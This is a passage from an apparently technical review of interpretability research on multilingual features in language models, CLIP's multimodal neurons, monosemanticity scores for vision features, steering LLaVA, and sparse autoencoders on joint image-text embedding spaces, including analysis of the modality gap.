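The 4-layer models did not show the pattern, and their layers all had similar scores. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that a model needs a minimum size for the pattern to emerge. But the 4-layer models also have fewer parameters than the 12-layer ones and were trained on less data and simpler text, and any of these differences could be responsible.

Older work on multilingual BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, also leaves open whether depth or training data explains the difference. K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, found that depth is integral to transferring what a model learns from one language to another, while vocabulary overlap matters very little. *What makes multilingual BERT multilingual?* (2020) reports that a large enough dataset is also necessary. Training a 4-layer model on the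 web text, or a 12-layer model on the stories, would separate the effects of depth and data.

The team then tested Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and found that the entropy score again rose in the middle layers. Limited GPU memory restricted the dictionary to about 4 features per dimension of the residual stream, instead of 32. The score also jumped in the last layer instead of falling. The team suspects a fault in the transcoder's training, since some last-layer features had small activations that barely affected the reconstruction but greatly changed the score. Like the overlap measure for Haiku, the entropy score weights faint and strong activations equally.

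### Switching the output language

Some language features in the late layers are active on 50 to 100 per cent of the tokens in their language. They are mostly inactive at the start of a sequence, where the text could still be French, English or German. In the attribution graphs, they receive much of their input directly from the tokens and from features in the early layers, so information about the language can reach the output without passing through the shared features. English had fewer of these features than other languages when it dominated the training data. The team interprets this to mean that English becomes the default output and needs less explicit marking, as Lindsey and colleagues proposed for Haiku.

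To test whether these features determine the output language, the team set the late-layer language features for the original language to zero and added those for another language, at the activations they had on a translation of the prompt. The answer in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, but making it the top prediction usually required changing more features or searching for a suitable intervention strength. The late-layer features therefore strongly influence the output language but don't fully determine it.

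### Why Arabic does worse

Even the balanced model was better in English than in the other languages. Harrasse and colleagues studied this gap with two kinds of prompt, one for the opposite of "men" and the other for the category of a set of items, such as football, cycling and baseball.

In the antonym task, one group of features links men with women and leads to the right answer, while a competing group copies "men" from the prompt. When the 90 per cent English model was given the Arabic prompt, the first group was missing from the attribution graph, and the model failed. The group appeared in Arabic from the 50 per cent mixture onwards. So the features for a particular concept could be missing in Arabic but present in English, even though the average entropy curve barely changed with the mixture.

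Strengthening the missing group of features and suppressing the copying group corrected the failures. The team searched for multipliers between 1 and 30 for the missing group and between −30 and −1 for the copying group. The result shows that the later layers can use the missing features in Arabic, but because the search ranges were so wide, it is weak evidence that the absence of these features was the main cause of the failures.

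The team attributes failures on the category task to how the tokeniser splits words. The balanced model failed only in Arabic, and strengthening the features that promote the word for "sports" fixed the failure. Although the tokeniser was trained on equal amounts of each language, it splits an Arabic word into 1.97 tokens on average, compared with 1.53 for English. The team classed 89 per cent of the Arabic fragments as meaningless, compared with 58 per cent of the English ones. For example, the Arabic for "the radar" becomes *al-r*, *ad* and *ar*, so the first fragment joins the article to the start of the noun.

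The model's first few layers then have to reassemble the word before they can represent its meaning. The more heavily the tokeniser split a language's words, the more weakly the tokens' starting vectors fed into the features needed for the answer. The correlation was −0.82, but it is weak evidence because the study covers only five languages. Extra training on one language improved how well the model reassembled words in Arabic and German but not in Chinese, where the team suspects that the model relies more on memorisation. Splitting therefore probably explains part of Arabic's weakness, but it doesn't account for every language's weakness.

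### Is sharing "architectural"?

The experiment by Harrasse and colleagues supports the conclusion that a shared space can emerge in the middle layers without English or any other dominant language. It doesn't establish their broader claim that this emergence is a fundamental architectural property, because they did not vary the architecture on its own, and the 4-layer models, which are also transformers, lacked the pattern.

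Training also matters. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) followed features through the training of BLOOM, a multilingual model. At an early checkpoint, many grammatical features were specific to one language, and the features shared by English and French detected punctuation and delimiters. Later, language-specific features merged into shared ones, and features for meanings appeared, such as the concept of a boss. A transcoder trained on a randomly initialised model would have tested whether architecture alone produces sharing, since that sharing should be present before training.

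The Appendix of the five-language study contains figures that seem to conflict with the idea that sharing is independent of English. In the balanced model, about 77 per cent of the features specific to each other language are also specific to English, and this rises to 84 per cent in the model trained on 90 per cent English. The study interprets the rise as convergence towards an English-dominated space. But it defines a feature as language-specific only if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature can meet this condition for two languages only if its activating sequences are split exactly evenly between them, so the sets should hardly overlap. The figures must come from some other calculation, and as they stand they support neither conclusion.

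Five languages are also a small sample, and three of them use the Latin alphabet. In the balanced model, English shared more features with French and German than with Arabic and Chinese. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) show how much writing systems can matter in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*. They rewrote Hindi, Chinese and other languages in Latin letters and used LAPE to find the units associated with each version. The overlap between the units for the original and rewritten text was usually below 0.3, and the overlap with English was close to zero. This held for both neurons and SAE features in Llama-3.2-1B, and the separation remained in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. Like SAE-LAPE, their test could easily miss shared features for meanings.

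Nobody has yet shown that the rise and fall measured by this score is independent of the training mixture in a large model. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) comes closer to the conditions needed to show this, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on nine languages, but it uses only one mixture, in which half of the text is English.

The entropy score also doesn't measure what a feature represents. A feature for commas gets the maximum score if it is equally active in all five languages. The French word *chat* means "cat", so a feature for the token "chat" that is equally active in French and English scores 0.69, the same as a feature for cats that is equally active in those two languages. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests that this is a problem in practice. It examines the features most consistently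 shared across six languages just before a model gave its answer. Several responded to the full stop or colon there, and others to the verb introducing the answer or to the start of a reasoning step. These features reflect a real similarity between the texts, but more in layout than in meaning.

Harrasse and colleagues partly address this by examining individual circuits. They grouped features by hand, using descriptions and the text that activated them most, and found shared groups in the middle layers for seasons, days of the week and opposites. Circuits for prepositions and determiners remained mostly language-specific. This makes sense because a concept such as winter can be the same in every language, while the choice between *de* and "of" depends on the language. But these circuits come from a few chosen prompts, whereas the entropy curve averages over all features. The researchers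 don't report how much of the curve's rise in the middle layers comes from features for meanings.

The study also doesn't compare its features with neurons, although each layer of the 12-layer models has 3,072 neurons and the same formula would apply to them. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) tracked individual neurons through pretraining and found that some, like dictionary features, came to respond to the same concept in several languages. Manipulating those neurons visibly changed the text the models generated.

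## Image features in CLIP's vision encoder and in vision-language assistants

Before Bricken and colleagues trained their first dictionaries, researchers knew of single neurons in CLIP that respond to one subject in several forms. CLIP, which OpenAI announced in January 2021, has a vision encoder that turns an image into a vector and a text encoder that does the same for a caption. Training moves an image's vector closer to the vector for its own caption and away from those for other captions. Goh, Olah and colleagues studied the vision encoder in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). Their main example was a ResNet, a type of convolutional network, with about 2,560 neurons in its final convolutional layer.

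### CLIP's multimodal neurons

One CLIP neuron responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him, spiders, and images of the word "spider". Neuroscientists had found a similar neuron in the human brain, which responds to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. Other CLIP neurons respond to an emotion, a brand or a region of the world. Another responds to the colour yellow and to images of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon".

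Some of these neurons work across languages. One for positive messages responds to images of "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", and to congratulations in English, German, Spanish and Indonesian, even though OpenAI had filtered the training data to keep English text. The team found no neuron that responded to the meaning of a word in a non-Latin script. Arabic or Chinese writing activated the neuron for the corresponding region, whatever the words meant. By contrast, the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to mentions of the bridge in Chinese, Russian and Greek text.

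"Text" here means words that appear in a picture, because the vision encoder receives only images. The Spider-Man neuron therefore responds to the look of a spider and the look of a written word. This can't show that typed text activates the same unit. Templeton and colleagues tested whether typed text and images activate the same features in Sonnet, but only for a handful of features.

The link between pictures and written words affects CLIP's output. When Goh's team overlaid the word "iPod" eight times on a photograph of a meerkat, CLIP classified the image as an iPod with 95.5 per cent probability. OpenAI's summary of the research, *multimodal neurons*, describes a finance neuron that responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". The researchers made CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank by activating this neuron with dollar signs. Added text changes many activations at once, so these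 attacks don't isolate the contribution of one neuron.

### What else the neurons respond to

Goh and colleagues checked one label by sorting about 650 images that activated a Donald Trump neuron to different degrees. More than 90 per cent of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. The neuron also responded, more weakly, to associates such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. Another neuron responds most strongly to the word "Ghana", and its highest activations come from flags, country names and other national symbols. Its medium activations, which are much more common, seem to depend mostly on the ethnicity of the people in the picture. The Golden Gate Bridge feature's name likewise fitted its strong activations much better than its weak ones.

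Some of the associations are offensive. OpenAI lists an immigration neuron that responds to Latin America, a Middle East neuron associated with terrorism, and a neuron active for both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

Other neurons respond to several subjects with no obvious connection in meaning. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. The researchers called such neurons "conjoined", because the subjects often overlap superficially, for instance in spelling. They suggested that the mixture might be left over from a stage of training when the network couldn't distinguish between the subjects, or might save space, as the superposition hypothesis predicts, but they hadn't ruled out coincidence.

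The CLIP researchers classed 76 per cent of a sample of 50 neurons from the final convolutional layer as interpretable, 18 per cent as polysemantic and 6 per cent as uninterpretable. Because the sample was small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be anywhere from 64 to 88 per cent. That is still far better than the result for the one-layer language model, where the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, but the tests differed. Bricken and colleagues rated units blind and used examples from the whole range of activations. The CLIP researchers looked mainly at each neuron's strongest inputs, where a polysemantic neuron can easily seem to respond to only one thing.

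*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2025) is less favourable to neurons. It traces each neuron's effect on the output through the later attention heads, instead of looking only at the images that activate the neuron. Each neuron had a significant effect for fewer than 2 per cent of images, yet it corresponded to several concepts, often as unrelated as ships and cars. The paper uses these mixtures to produce images that fool CLIP.

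Many concepts also have no neuron of their own. CLIP could often recognise that a photograph came from San Francisco, but OpenAI found no San Francisco neuron, and the concept did not break down neatly into units such as "California" and "city". Most of the people CLIP recognises have no dedicated neuron either. OpenAI suspected that the model represents San Francisco as a direction or in some more complicated way. If it is a direction, an SAE might find it.

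### A score for how alike a unit's images are

Looking through images by hand is too slow for thousands of units. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed an automatic monosemanticity score, on the assumption that the images that activate a monosemantic unit should resemble each other. They compute it in four steps:

1. Run a large set of images through a separate vision model, DINOv2, and calculate the cosine similarity $s_{nm}$ between its vectors for each pair of images.
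2. Record the unit's activation on every image and rescale the values so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Call the result $\tilde{a}_n$.
3. Give each pair of images the weight $\tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m$, which is large only if both images activate the unit strongly.
4. Average the similarities using these weights.

$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m}$$

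The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. With that formula, a unit active on few images would score near zero however similar those images were, so the reported scores of up to 1.00 must come from dividing by the total weight.

Suppose the set contains images of two parrots, a ruler and a phone. The two parrot images have a similarity of 0.9, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.1. A unit with activations of 1 and 0.8 on the parrots and 0 on the rest scores 0.9, because only the parrot pair has nonzero weight. If the unit also has an activation of 0.9 on the ruler, the score drops to 0.36.

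Pach and colleagues checked the score against human judgement. Annotators saw the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two units and chose the set that looked more focused on one thing. The majority choice agreed with the score for 79 per cent of pairs across 1,000 pairs of units. Agreement was 56 per cent, close to chance, when the scores differed by less than 0.1, and over 90 per cent when they differed by more than 0.8.

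A low score doesn't always mean that a unit is polysemantic, because broad concepts cover varied images. A feature for all birds may be perfectly monosemantic and still score lower than one for parrots. The team trained a Matryoshka SAE, whose features form nested groups that each have to reconstruct the activations, on photographs of plants, animals and other organisms. The smallest group, which tends to learn broad categories, had an average score of 0.06, compared with 0.24 for the last and largest group.

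### Scores for features and for the model's coordinates

In their main experiments, Pach and colleagues used a transformer version of CLIP's vision encoder. They trained their SAEs on the token that summarises the whole image, using ImageNet photographs and allowing about 20 active features per image. The table gives their results for Matryoshka SAEs on the encoder's 768-dimensional final output. The last column measures similarity with another CLIP model instead of DINOv2.

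| Units scored | Number of units | Best score | Average score | Average, CLIP as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original coordinates | 768 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Features, ×1 | 768 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| Features, ×2 | 1,536 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Features, ×4 | 3,072 | 0.89 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Features, ×8 | 6,144 | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Features, ×16 | 12,288 | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| Features, ×64 | 49,152 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.54 |

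Even the dictionary with only 768 features scored much higher than the 768 original coordinates, and about 90 per cent of its features outscored them. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on having more units. Sparsity accounts for much of it. When the team allowed only one active feature per image, the average score rose to 0.37, but the dictionary explained only 31 per cent of the variance in the activations. With 50 active features, it explained 75 per cent, and the average score fell to 0.07. A dictionary that uses one feature per image comes close to sorting images into groups, so it can score well while missing most of what the model represents.

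The best score rises with dictionary size, but the average falls beyond 3,072 features. Larger dictionaries still contain more features above any given score because they have more features overall. A perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, since a feature active on only two almost identical photographs would get one.

With CLIP as the measure of image similarity, the original coordinates score 0.48, because CLIP's vectors for unrelated images are already fairly similar. The difference between coordinates and features therefore looks much smaller than with DINOv2. As a share of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score, however, the 768-feature dictionary's gain is 15 per cent with DINOv2 and 21 per cent with CLIP. Features thus score higher than coordinates with both models, but the apparent tenfold increase under DINOv2 mostly reflects a baseline close to zero.

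However, the comparison provides little evidence about neurons. Pach and colleagues call the original coordinates neurons, but these are axes of the residual stream or of the encoder's output, and the experiment does not include MLP neurons.

The score also disadvantages densely active units. A coordinate has some value on every image, and after rescaling most of these values fall near the middle. Almost every pair of images then gets a similar weight, so the score is close to the average similarity of the whole image set. With 50,000 images and typical rescaled activations of 0.5, a coordinate whose 100 strongest images all showed koalas would score only about 0.00001 more than one whose strongest images were a random mixture. The reported scores fit this explanation, since their standard deviation across the 768 coordinates is 0.0002.

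The human ratings partly avoid the problem, because annotators saw only the most strongly activating images and the sample included original coordinates. But the published agreement rates combine coordinates and features. A fairer test would score the MLP neurons after setting weak activations to zero and include the ResNet neurons that Goh and colleagues found easy to interpret.

### Steering LLaVA through its vision encoder

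A vision-language assistant is a language model that can take images as well as text. LLaVA, an open example, combines CLIP's vision encoder with the language model Vicuna. The encoder produces a vector for each patch of the image, and a small network maps these vectors into the space of Vicuna's word vectors. Vicuna then processes the mapped vectors together with the words of the prompt.

Pach and colleagues inserted an SAE with about 65,000 features between the encoder and the connector, set one feature to a chosen value $\alpha$ at every image token, and passed the reconstruction to the rest of LLaVA. They gave LLaVA a plain white image and asked for a short love poem. As they raised the activation of a feature for pencils, the poem first mentioned attributes of pencils and eventually described nothing else. When they set a feature for knives to a negative enough value, LLaVA stopped mentioning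 the knives in a photograph of a cutting board but still described the strawberries.

For a larger test, the team asked LLaVA to name what was in the image in exactly one word, then used CLIP to measure how similar that word was to the 16 images that most strongly activate the steered feature. On the white image, the average similarity over 1,000 features rose from 0.212 without steering to 0.259 with it. Random pairs of images and class names averaged 0.185, and correct pairs averaged 0.283. The increase from steering is about half of the gap between random and correct pairs. The paper reports it as 22 per cent, relative to the unsteered score.

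This is good evidence for the features' labels, because the SAE learned the features from images alone and their effects appeared in words. It also shows that Vicuna can use a direction in the vision encoder to produce the right word. But the text prompt never passes through the vision encoder, so the typed word "pencil" cannot activate the pencil feature. The feature is cleanly visual, and this evidence doesn't show whether Vicuna represents pencils the same way when it reads about them.

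### Describing features from a blank image

In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) used vision-language assistants to label features in the assistants' own vision encoders. They trained SAEs with 8,192 features on the encoders of Google's Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B. To label a feature, they gave the assistant a white image, added the feature's direction at every position in the vision encoder, and asked the assistant to describe what it saw. They used the answer as the label.

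The usual way to label a feature is to show a model the images that activate it most and ask what they have in common. To compare the two, the researchers gave each label to an image generator and checked whether the generated pictures activated the feature. The table shows the probability that a generated picture activated the feature more than a random photograph did, so 0.5 is chance.

| Source of the label | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
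|---|---|---|
| Steering on a blank image | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Five strongest images, with heat maps of the activation | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| Both together | 0.838 | 0.833 |

Steering alone produced the worst labels, but it added information that the images lacked. Random directions and shuffled features did substantially worse than real features, so the labels depend on the particular feature. Labels also improved when the researchers replaced Gemma's 4-billion-parameter language model with a 12-billion and then a 27-billion one. Some of the errors in the labels therefore come from the language model that writes them, and a poor label doesn't prove that the feature is unclear.

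Steering avoids labelling a feature after something that often appears alongside what it represents. A feature for branches, for example, may be most active on photographs of birds, because birds often sit on branches. From the images, the model called one such feature "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering produced a description of thin, intertwined branches with dark berries. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features on which the two methods differed most. In more than 40 per cent of cases, labels from images with heat maps described an animal where steering had described a background. Because these features were chosen for their large differences, the mistake is presumably less common among features in general.

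The two assistants give similar results, although Gemma's vision encoder stayed frozen while the language model trained and InternVL3's trained jointly with its language model. So a language model can learn to read visual directions that its own training did not shape. This doesn't show whether the language model has a matching direction of its own for text. Some features would be hard to match anyway, such as one that responds to blurred backgrounds, which appear in photographs much more often than captions mention them.

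### One dictionary for image patches and words

Image and text tokens pass through the same layers of the assistant's language model, so one dictionary can be trained on both. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, trained such dictionaries on the residual stream of Qwen2.5-VL-7B at layers 5, 10, 15 and 20, treating image patches and text tokens alike and allowing 256 active features per token.

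To test for sharing, they collected the image regions and caption words on which each feature was strongly active, and hid everything else. A vision-language model described each image region. A larger language model then summarised what the regions had in common, did the same for the words, and decided whether the two summaries described the same concept.

Ordinary SAEs often gave untidy visual features, such as a park bench feature that was also active on the grass. To address this, Liao and colleagues divided each image into regions of nearby patches that attend to each other. They then added two penalties to the training loss, one for features that are active in several regions and one for regions that use many different features.

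Both penalties use the square root of the number of patches in a region that activate a feature. If four patches in one region activate a feature, the first penalty is $(\sqrt{4})^2 = 4$, ignoring constants. If the four patches are in four different regions, it is $(1+1+1+1)^2 = 16$. The second penalty is 2 when four patches in a region activate the same feature, and 4 when each activates a different one.

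At layer 15, the average overlap between a feature's active patches and its best-matching region rose from 0.516 to 0.594. The new dictionaries also used fewer active features and still explained more than 99 per cent of the variance. The overlap result is partly circular because the test regions come from the same grouping method that shaped the features during training. Better overlap with regions drawn by people would be stronger evidence.

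The effect on sharing between images and text was smaller. The proportion of features with matching image and text summaries rose by 4.3 per cent at layer 5, and the average gain in consistency was 3.08 per cent. This slight increase in agreement accompanied tidier visual features, even though the penalties applied only to image patches. Liao and colleagues attribute this to the dictionary that image and text tokens share. If a feature responds to a mixture of bench and grass in images, its text examples may also be harder to summarise as one concept.

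They also found that features were less monosemantic on images than on text, with scores of 0.492 and 0.869 respectively at layer 15. The difference may be real, but the raw scores are weak evidence for it, because they are comparable only if unrelated images and unrelated texts have the same baseline score. The results for CLIP's coordinates show that this baseline can be 0.01 or 0.48 depending on the model that judges similarity.

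The test for matching summaries has two weaknesses. The researchers ranked image examples by the feature's activation multiplied by its overlap with a region, which removes many cases where the activation is scattered over unrelated parts of a picture. A language model may also accept a loose match, such as "outdoor scenes" and "nature". Comparing the image summary of one feature with the text summary of another would show how often the model finds a match by chance.

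Training the SAE on both image and text tokens makes the results harder to interpret than those for Claude 3 Sonnet, whose dictionaries were trained only on text, because the SAE may have joined two different directions into one feature. It can also learn separate image and text features for a concept that the model represents in nearly the same direction for both. Matching summaries for images and text therefore show only that the same feature responds to both. To test whether the model uses a feature for both, researchers could find it from text, turn it down while the assistant processes a photograph, and see whether the corresponding object disappears from the assistant's description.

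### At what depth the sharing appears

Liao and colleagues found features with matching summaries as early as layer 5, but this doesn't settle where sharing begins. An earlier experiment on a text transformer with image input suggests that sharing happens inside the language model. The image tokens did not correspond to interpretable words when they entered the model, which translated them into language in later layers. Some individual neurons were active for particular image content, and changing them could remove concepts from the captions. Single neurons can therefore link images with words in a language model, as well as in CLIP's vision encoder.

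Lindsey and colleagues applied an overlap measure to translated paragraphs in Haiku. Applying it at each layer to photographs and their captions, with unrelated captions as the baseline, could show more directly at what depth images and text come to share features. A photograph contains many details that its caption omits, so even a model with fully shared concepts would score well below 1. The change from layer to layer would therefore be more informative than the absolute score.

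### Building the correspondence into training

Some researchers train the correspondence directly. Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SAVERA*, connected DINOv2, which had trained without text, to the language model Vicuna by passing both models' activations through one sparse encoder. They point out that using the same sparse coordinates doesn't guarantee that a coordinate means the same thing for images and text. They therefore added a loss that compares each unit's activations on a set of images with its activations on the matching captions:

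$$a \sum_i (1 - r_{ii})^2 + b \sum_{i \neq j} r_{ij}^2$$

$r_{ii}$ is the correlation between unit $i$'s activations on the images and on the captions, and $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between one unit's image activations and another's text activations. The constants $a$ and $b$ set the weight of each sum. A unit with a correlation of 0.2 adds 0.64 to the first sum, while one with a correlation of 0.9 adds only 0.01. The second sum penalizes correlation between one unit's image activations and another's text activations. Another loss matches whole images with whole captions.

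Because the loss forces the units to be shared, finding shared units after training is not evidence that DINOv2 and Vicuna already represented the concepts alike. But $r_{ii}$ would be a useful measurement for an ordinary dictionary, which is trained without such a loss. It accounts for activation strength and doesn't need a language model to judge two summaries. CLIP's own training requires only that the output vectors of an image and its caption be similar, not that any one feature be active on both. *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations* introduces a score for how specific each CLIP feature is to one modality.

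## CLIP's joint image-text space: one concept, two directions

A dictionary trained on the outputs of CLIP's two encoders can have features that are active for both photographs and captions, whereas one trained inside the vision encoder never receives typed text. The encoders have separate weights, but both output vectors with the same number of dimensions (512 in the smaller models), which CLIP rescales to unit length. The dot product of an image's vector and a caption's vector is then their cosine similarity, which CLIP uses to score how well the two match.

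CLIP's training loss converts an image's scores with all the captions in a batch into probabilities, and it is low when the correct caption gets most of the probability. It treats each caption's scores with the images in the same way. Only the differences between scores matter, so an image that scores 0.25 with its own caption and 0.15 with the others has the same loss as one that scores 0.95 and 0.85. CLIP can therefore match images with captions very well without ever placing a photograph and its caption at the same point in the joint space.

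CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy separate cone-shaped regions of the space, a separation known as the modality gap. *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that two images, or two captions, are on average significantly closer to each other than an image is to a caption. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the gap to the difference between the average image vector and the average text vector. It also reports that nearly all earlier attempts to close the gap, for example by shifting these averages together, made CLIP worse at matching images with text.

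### Most features are active for one modality

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained SAEs on the outputs of CLIP, two later models of the same kind (SigLIP and SigLIP2), and AIMv2, which learns by predicting sequences of image patches and words. The training data were 600,000 vectors from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. For each feature they computed a modality score, the share of its average activation that comes from images:

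$$\text{modality score}_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[z_i] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[z_i]}$$

A feature with an average activation of 0.09 on images and 0.01 on captions scores 0.9. In all four models, the scores clustered near 0 and 1, with a smaller group around 0.5. When the team weighted features by how much they were used, almost all of the activation came from features nearly exclusive to one modality. In this modality split, the same concept activates one feature in images and another in text.

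The split doesn't seem to be an accident of training. Researchers trained five SigLIP2 dictionaries of 4,096 features from different random seeds and matched their features as closely as possible. The average similarity was 0.92 among the 512 most used features, which accounted for about 99 per cent of the activation, but only 0.16 across all features. The most used features also changed little when the training mixture went from five images per caption to five captions per image. The unstable features include rare but coherent ones, such as one for yaks, so a second training run is least likely to reproduce the features for particular things.

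A feature that is active only on images might simply indicate that the input is an image. To check, the researchers used each feature's direction as a classifier for telling images from text. Many heavily used features were good classifiers, but a substantial number, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, did little better than guessing, even though they are active only on images or only on text.

The SAE's sparsity rule can make a feature active in only one modality even when its direction fits both equally well. Suppose an SAE keeps only its two largest activations. On a caption, baseball reaches 0.5, player 0.4 and grass 0.1, so the SAE keeps the baseball feature. On a photograph, baseball again reaches 0.5, but grass reaches 0.7 and stadium lights 0.6, so the SAE sets baseball to zero. Some of the modality split may therefore come from the SAE rather than from CLIP.

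The researchers also measured links between image features and text features with a bridge score. For features $i$ and $j$ with directions $d_i$ and $d_j$, it is

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[z_i^{\text{image}}\, z_j^{\text{text}}\right] \times (d_i \cdot d_j)$$

where the average is over matching images and captions. The score is high when the two features are often active on the same pair and point in similar directions. A feature for pictures of surfboards, for example, had strong links to a cluster of text features for related descriptions. The score is useful for finding candidates, but it mixes two questions. A low value could mean that the features represent different concepts, or that they represent the same concept in different directions. The first factor also isn't corrected for how common each feature is, so two features that are active on nearly everything get a high value.

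### The baseball features

In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether image and text features represent the same concept and whether they have the same direction. For each of CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2, they trained one SAE on the vectors of COCO images and another on the vectors of the captions, each with 8,192 features. They then computed the correlation between the activations of every image feature and every text feature over matching image-caption pairs. A high correlation suggests that two features represent the same concept. Finally, they compared the features' directions using cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity).

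In CLIP, one image feature and one text feature both responded to baseball. Their activations had a correlation of 0.67, but their directions were a cosine distance of 0.42 apart, an angle of about 55 degrees. A pair of features for policemen had a cosine distance of 0.50. In all four models, pairs with higher correlations tended to be closer in direction, but even at correlations of 0.8 and above, the distances were typically clearly above zero. Larger versions of the four models showed the same pattern.

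The two baseball directions are still clearly related. Their cosine similarity is 0.58, whereas two random directions in 512 dimensions nearly always have a cosine similarity within 0.1 of zero. Their cosine distance of 0.42 is probably not just the overall gap between the photograph and caption averages, because each SAE could also learn a constant vector, which can absorb an offset common to all photographs or all captions.

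A natural control would be to train two SAEs on images alone, match their features by correlation, and measure the distance between the matched directions. Lee and colleagues did not report one. Some distance would appear even within one modality, because features vary between training runs. The similarity of 0.92 that Papadimitriou and colleagues found for heavily used features suggests that this distance would be much less than 0.42. However, they paired features by direction, which gives a higher similarity than pairing by correlation would.

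The image and text directions could also differ because photographs of baseball regularly contain something that captions leave out. Suppose a photograph's vector is 0.8 times a baseball direction plus 0.6 times a direction for a grassy field, while the caption's is 0.8 times the same baseball direction plus 0.6 times a direction for sports writing. If the extra part is nearly always present, an SAE will learn it together with baseball as one feature, because one active feature is sparser than two. The two learned directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.64, close to the observed 0.58, even though baseball itself has one direction. Photographs of a baseball on a plain background would help to distinguish this from a real difference between the image and text directions for baseball.

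### When reconstruction separates or merges directions

Lee and colleagues also worked out what an SAE trained on both modalities should do if the directions really differ. Let $\phi_i$ be the direction of concept $i$ in images, $\psi_i$ its direction in text, and $z_i \geq 0$ its strength, with all directions of length 1. An image vector $x$ and its caption's vector $y$ are

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i \phi_i \qquad y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i \psi_i$$

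The image and caption contain the same $n$ concepts at the same strengths, and only the directions differ. For the proofs, the SAE has $m$ features, uses each feature's direction as its encoder weights too, and keeps only the largest activation. Each concept is absent with probability $s$, and the results hold as $s$ approaches 1, when an input that contains any concept usually contains just one.

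If $m \geq 2n$, the reconstruction loss is lowest, to leading order, when the dictionary is

$$W = [\,\Phi \;\; \Psi \;\; 0\,]$$

in any order, where the columns of $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ are the image directions and text directions. In words, the SAE gives every direction its own feature and leaves the rest unused. The loss contains no reward for using one feature for both baseball photographs and the word "baseball", and separate features rebuild both more accurately.

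If $m < 2n$, there are too few features, and some directions have to share one. Call the $2n$ directions $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_{2n}$, and let $\mu_i$ be the average squared strength of the corresponding concept when it is present. The best dictionary divides the directions into $m$ groups $A_1, \dots, A_m$ so as to maximise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} \lambda_{\max}\!\left(\sum_{i \in A_j} \mu_i\, \theta_i \theta_i^{\top}\right)$$

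Here $\lambda_{\max}$, the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, is the most squared length that any single direction can capture from the group. Its eigenvector becomes the group's feature direction. If no two of the original directions lie on the same line, some error remains.

The baseball pair shows how much is lost. Choose coordinates so that the midway direction is (1, 0), and consider only the plane containing the two vectors:

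$$\phi = (0.889,\ 0.458) \qquad \psi = (0.889,\ -0.458)$$

Their dot product is 0.79 − 0.21 = 0.58, which matches the measured value. A single feature pointing midway between the two vectors activates at 0.889 on both and reconstructs both as (0.889, 0). The part missing from each has length 0.458, so each vector loses 0.458², or 21 per cent, of its squared length. In general, the loss is $(1-\rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is the cosine similarity. The policeman pair would lose 25 per cent.

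An SAE with too few features may merge the wrong directions. Suppose the directions for softball photographs and baseball photographs have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Merging them loses 10 per cent of each vector's squared length, so an SAE that has to save one feature will merge the two sports' photographs before it merges baseball photographs with baseball captions. It would then have one image feature for both sports and a separate text feature for baseball.

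Lee and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic data with 1,024 concepts in both modalities and 512 in each modality alone, which makes 3,072 directions. An SAE with 8,192 features had more than enough features to represent each direction separately, as the first result implies it should, yet it still merged many image and text directions that were close but not identical. Training may not reach the best solution, and dead features, noise and the limit on active features may also contribute. The synthetic data capped the similarity between different concepts at 0.3, so a mistaken merger like the one between baseball and softball was unlikely.

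### Losses that force joint activation

If the reconstruction loss doesn't reward shared features, researchers can add a term that does. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, train on matching pairs and add a group-sparse loss. For image activations $z$ and caption activations $w$, it is

$$\sum_i \sqrt{z_i^2 + w_i^2}$$

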